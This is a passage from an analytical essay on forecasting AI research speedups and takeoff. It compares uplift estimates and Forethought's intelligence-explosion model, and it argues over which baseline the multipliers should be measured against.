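The finding implies far more help from AI than the 2x coding uplift Kokotajlo assumed in August. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Redwood Research assumes, a 1.7x overall speedup requires algorithms to advance about twice as fast. With the exponents from Kwa's July note for METR (2026), that takes a researcher uplift of about 3.7x. If all of that uplift came from coding, researchers would need about 14 times as much code. AI also helps with other work, so the true coding uplift is probably lower, but the gap is wide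 enough to explain why the forecast changed so much. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. He points out that on an exponential path, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

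Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses different evidence to reject forecasts of this kind. He reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. This is a strong objection to forecasts that start from time horizons, but it bears less directly on the uplift method, since AI that finishes only short tasks can still speed people up a lot. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less detail than OpenAI, but the November forecast relies heavily on an assessment whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such scenarios who thought the report "is missing too much".

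### Forethought's estimate of a takeoff

A takeoff model has to estimate how fast progress runs once AI can do all of the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8 times. By software they mean every source of AI progress except additional compute. They imagine a company with a fixed supply of chips replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much cognitive labour.

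They compare several ways of estimating the initial speedup:

| Method | Speedup in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total speedup | 10x |
| Asking the same researchers about each source of speedup separately | 28x |
| Asking researchers how much having less compute would slow them down | 21x |
| Analysis in *AI 2027* of AI that matches the best human coders | 5x |
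| A simple economic model | 15x |

The researchers' answers to the first question averaged 5x for all AI progress. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 10x because they attribute half of progress to software. In the economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8x, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5x, for a total of 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a median lower than most of these results, partly because less capable AI will already have found many of the easier improvements.

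Davidson and Houlden's baseline is a historical rate, but in one caption they describe the same factor as a comparison with "today". The two were close in August 2025, so the difference hardly mattered then, but it matters for anyone reading the paper after METR's assessment. At the upper end of Cotra's range, which fits Davidson and Houlden's even split between compute and software, Anthropic's algorithms now advance about three times as fast as before. Their median speed-up of 8x would then be only about 2.7 times Anthropic's present pace, and their low end of 2x would be slower than that pace.

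Fully automated research is unlikely to be slower than partly automated research, so a reader should discard the part of the range below 3x. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 15% of it below 3x. The median of the remaining distribution is 9.8x, or 3.3 times Anthropic's present pace. This adjustment is rough because METR's comparison period began in 2024, when progress may already have been faster than the 2020–2024 average, and because the 3x figure covers only one company.

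The headline result needs the same conversion. Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the old pace, into less than one year. For a company that already moves twice as fast, three of those years equal a year and a half at its current pace. The resulting AI would be just as capable, but the company's staff would notice a smaller change of pace.

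One variant of their model follows the gradual arrival of automated research, so it starts from a stated level of help, with AI adding 10% to the pace of software progress. The boost then rises in a straight line for five years. If that path started when the paper came out, its median would be about 3x by November 2026, close to the figure from Cotra's reasoning. The agreement may be luck, but readers can check such a path before full automation arrives.

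The chance of three years of progress in one year is almost the same in this variant, at 59% compared with 56%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. The authors think this is because the variant uses more optimistic values for how well research pays off and for how far software is from its limits.

### The case for a recent baseline in a model

Lifland has a point that a recent baseline is convenient for modelling, because a forecaster who uses one doesn't need to know how fast research would go without AI, which the AI Futures Project had to simulate. But it is convenient only if the multiplier, the target and the measured pace all refer to the same date.

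The target is the hardest of these to convert to a new baseline. An Automated Coder that gives a 20x speedup over no AI gives 10x over present AI if present AI gives 2x, but about 13x if present AI gives 1.5x. A forecaster who changes the baseline still has to know how much AI helps today, so the uncertainty moves from the starting point to the target. Removing it would require estimating the target relative to present AI directly, for instance by asking researchers how much faster an Automated Coder would make their work than their current tools do.

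The measured pace is also an average over a period. Suppose AI sped up research by 1.3x on average while a forecaster was measuring progress, and the speedup has since reached 1.7x. A future pace 10 times the no-AI pace would be 7.7 times the average pace of that period and 5.9 times today's pace. Multiplying the average pace by 5.9 would underestimate the future pace by almost a quarter.

These problems disappear if a model keeps its multipliers on one baseline and divides them:

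future pace = measured pace × (future multiplier ÷ average multiplier during the measurement)

When a model multiplies a measured pace, the baseline cancels, so a forecaster can use either no AI or the AI of a fixed date, including a recent one. Kwa's model does this with no AI as the baseline. For extrapolating the speedup's excess over 1, however, no AI is the better baseline. Almost all the surveys and trials that supply the inputs also compare with no AI, so using that baseline requires fewer conversions.
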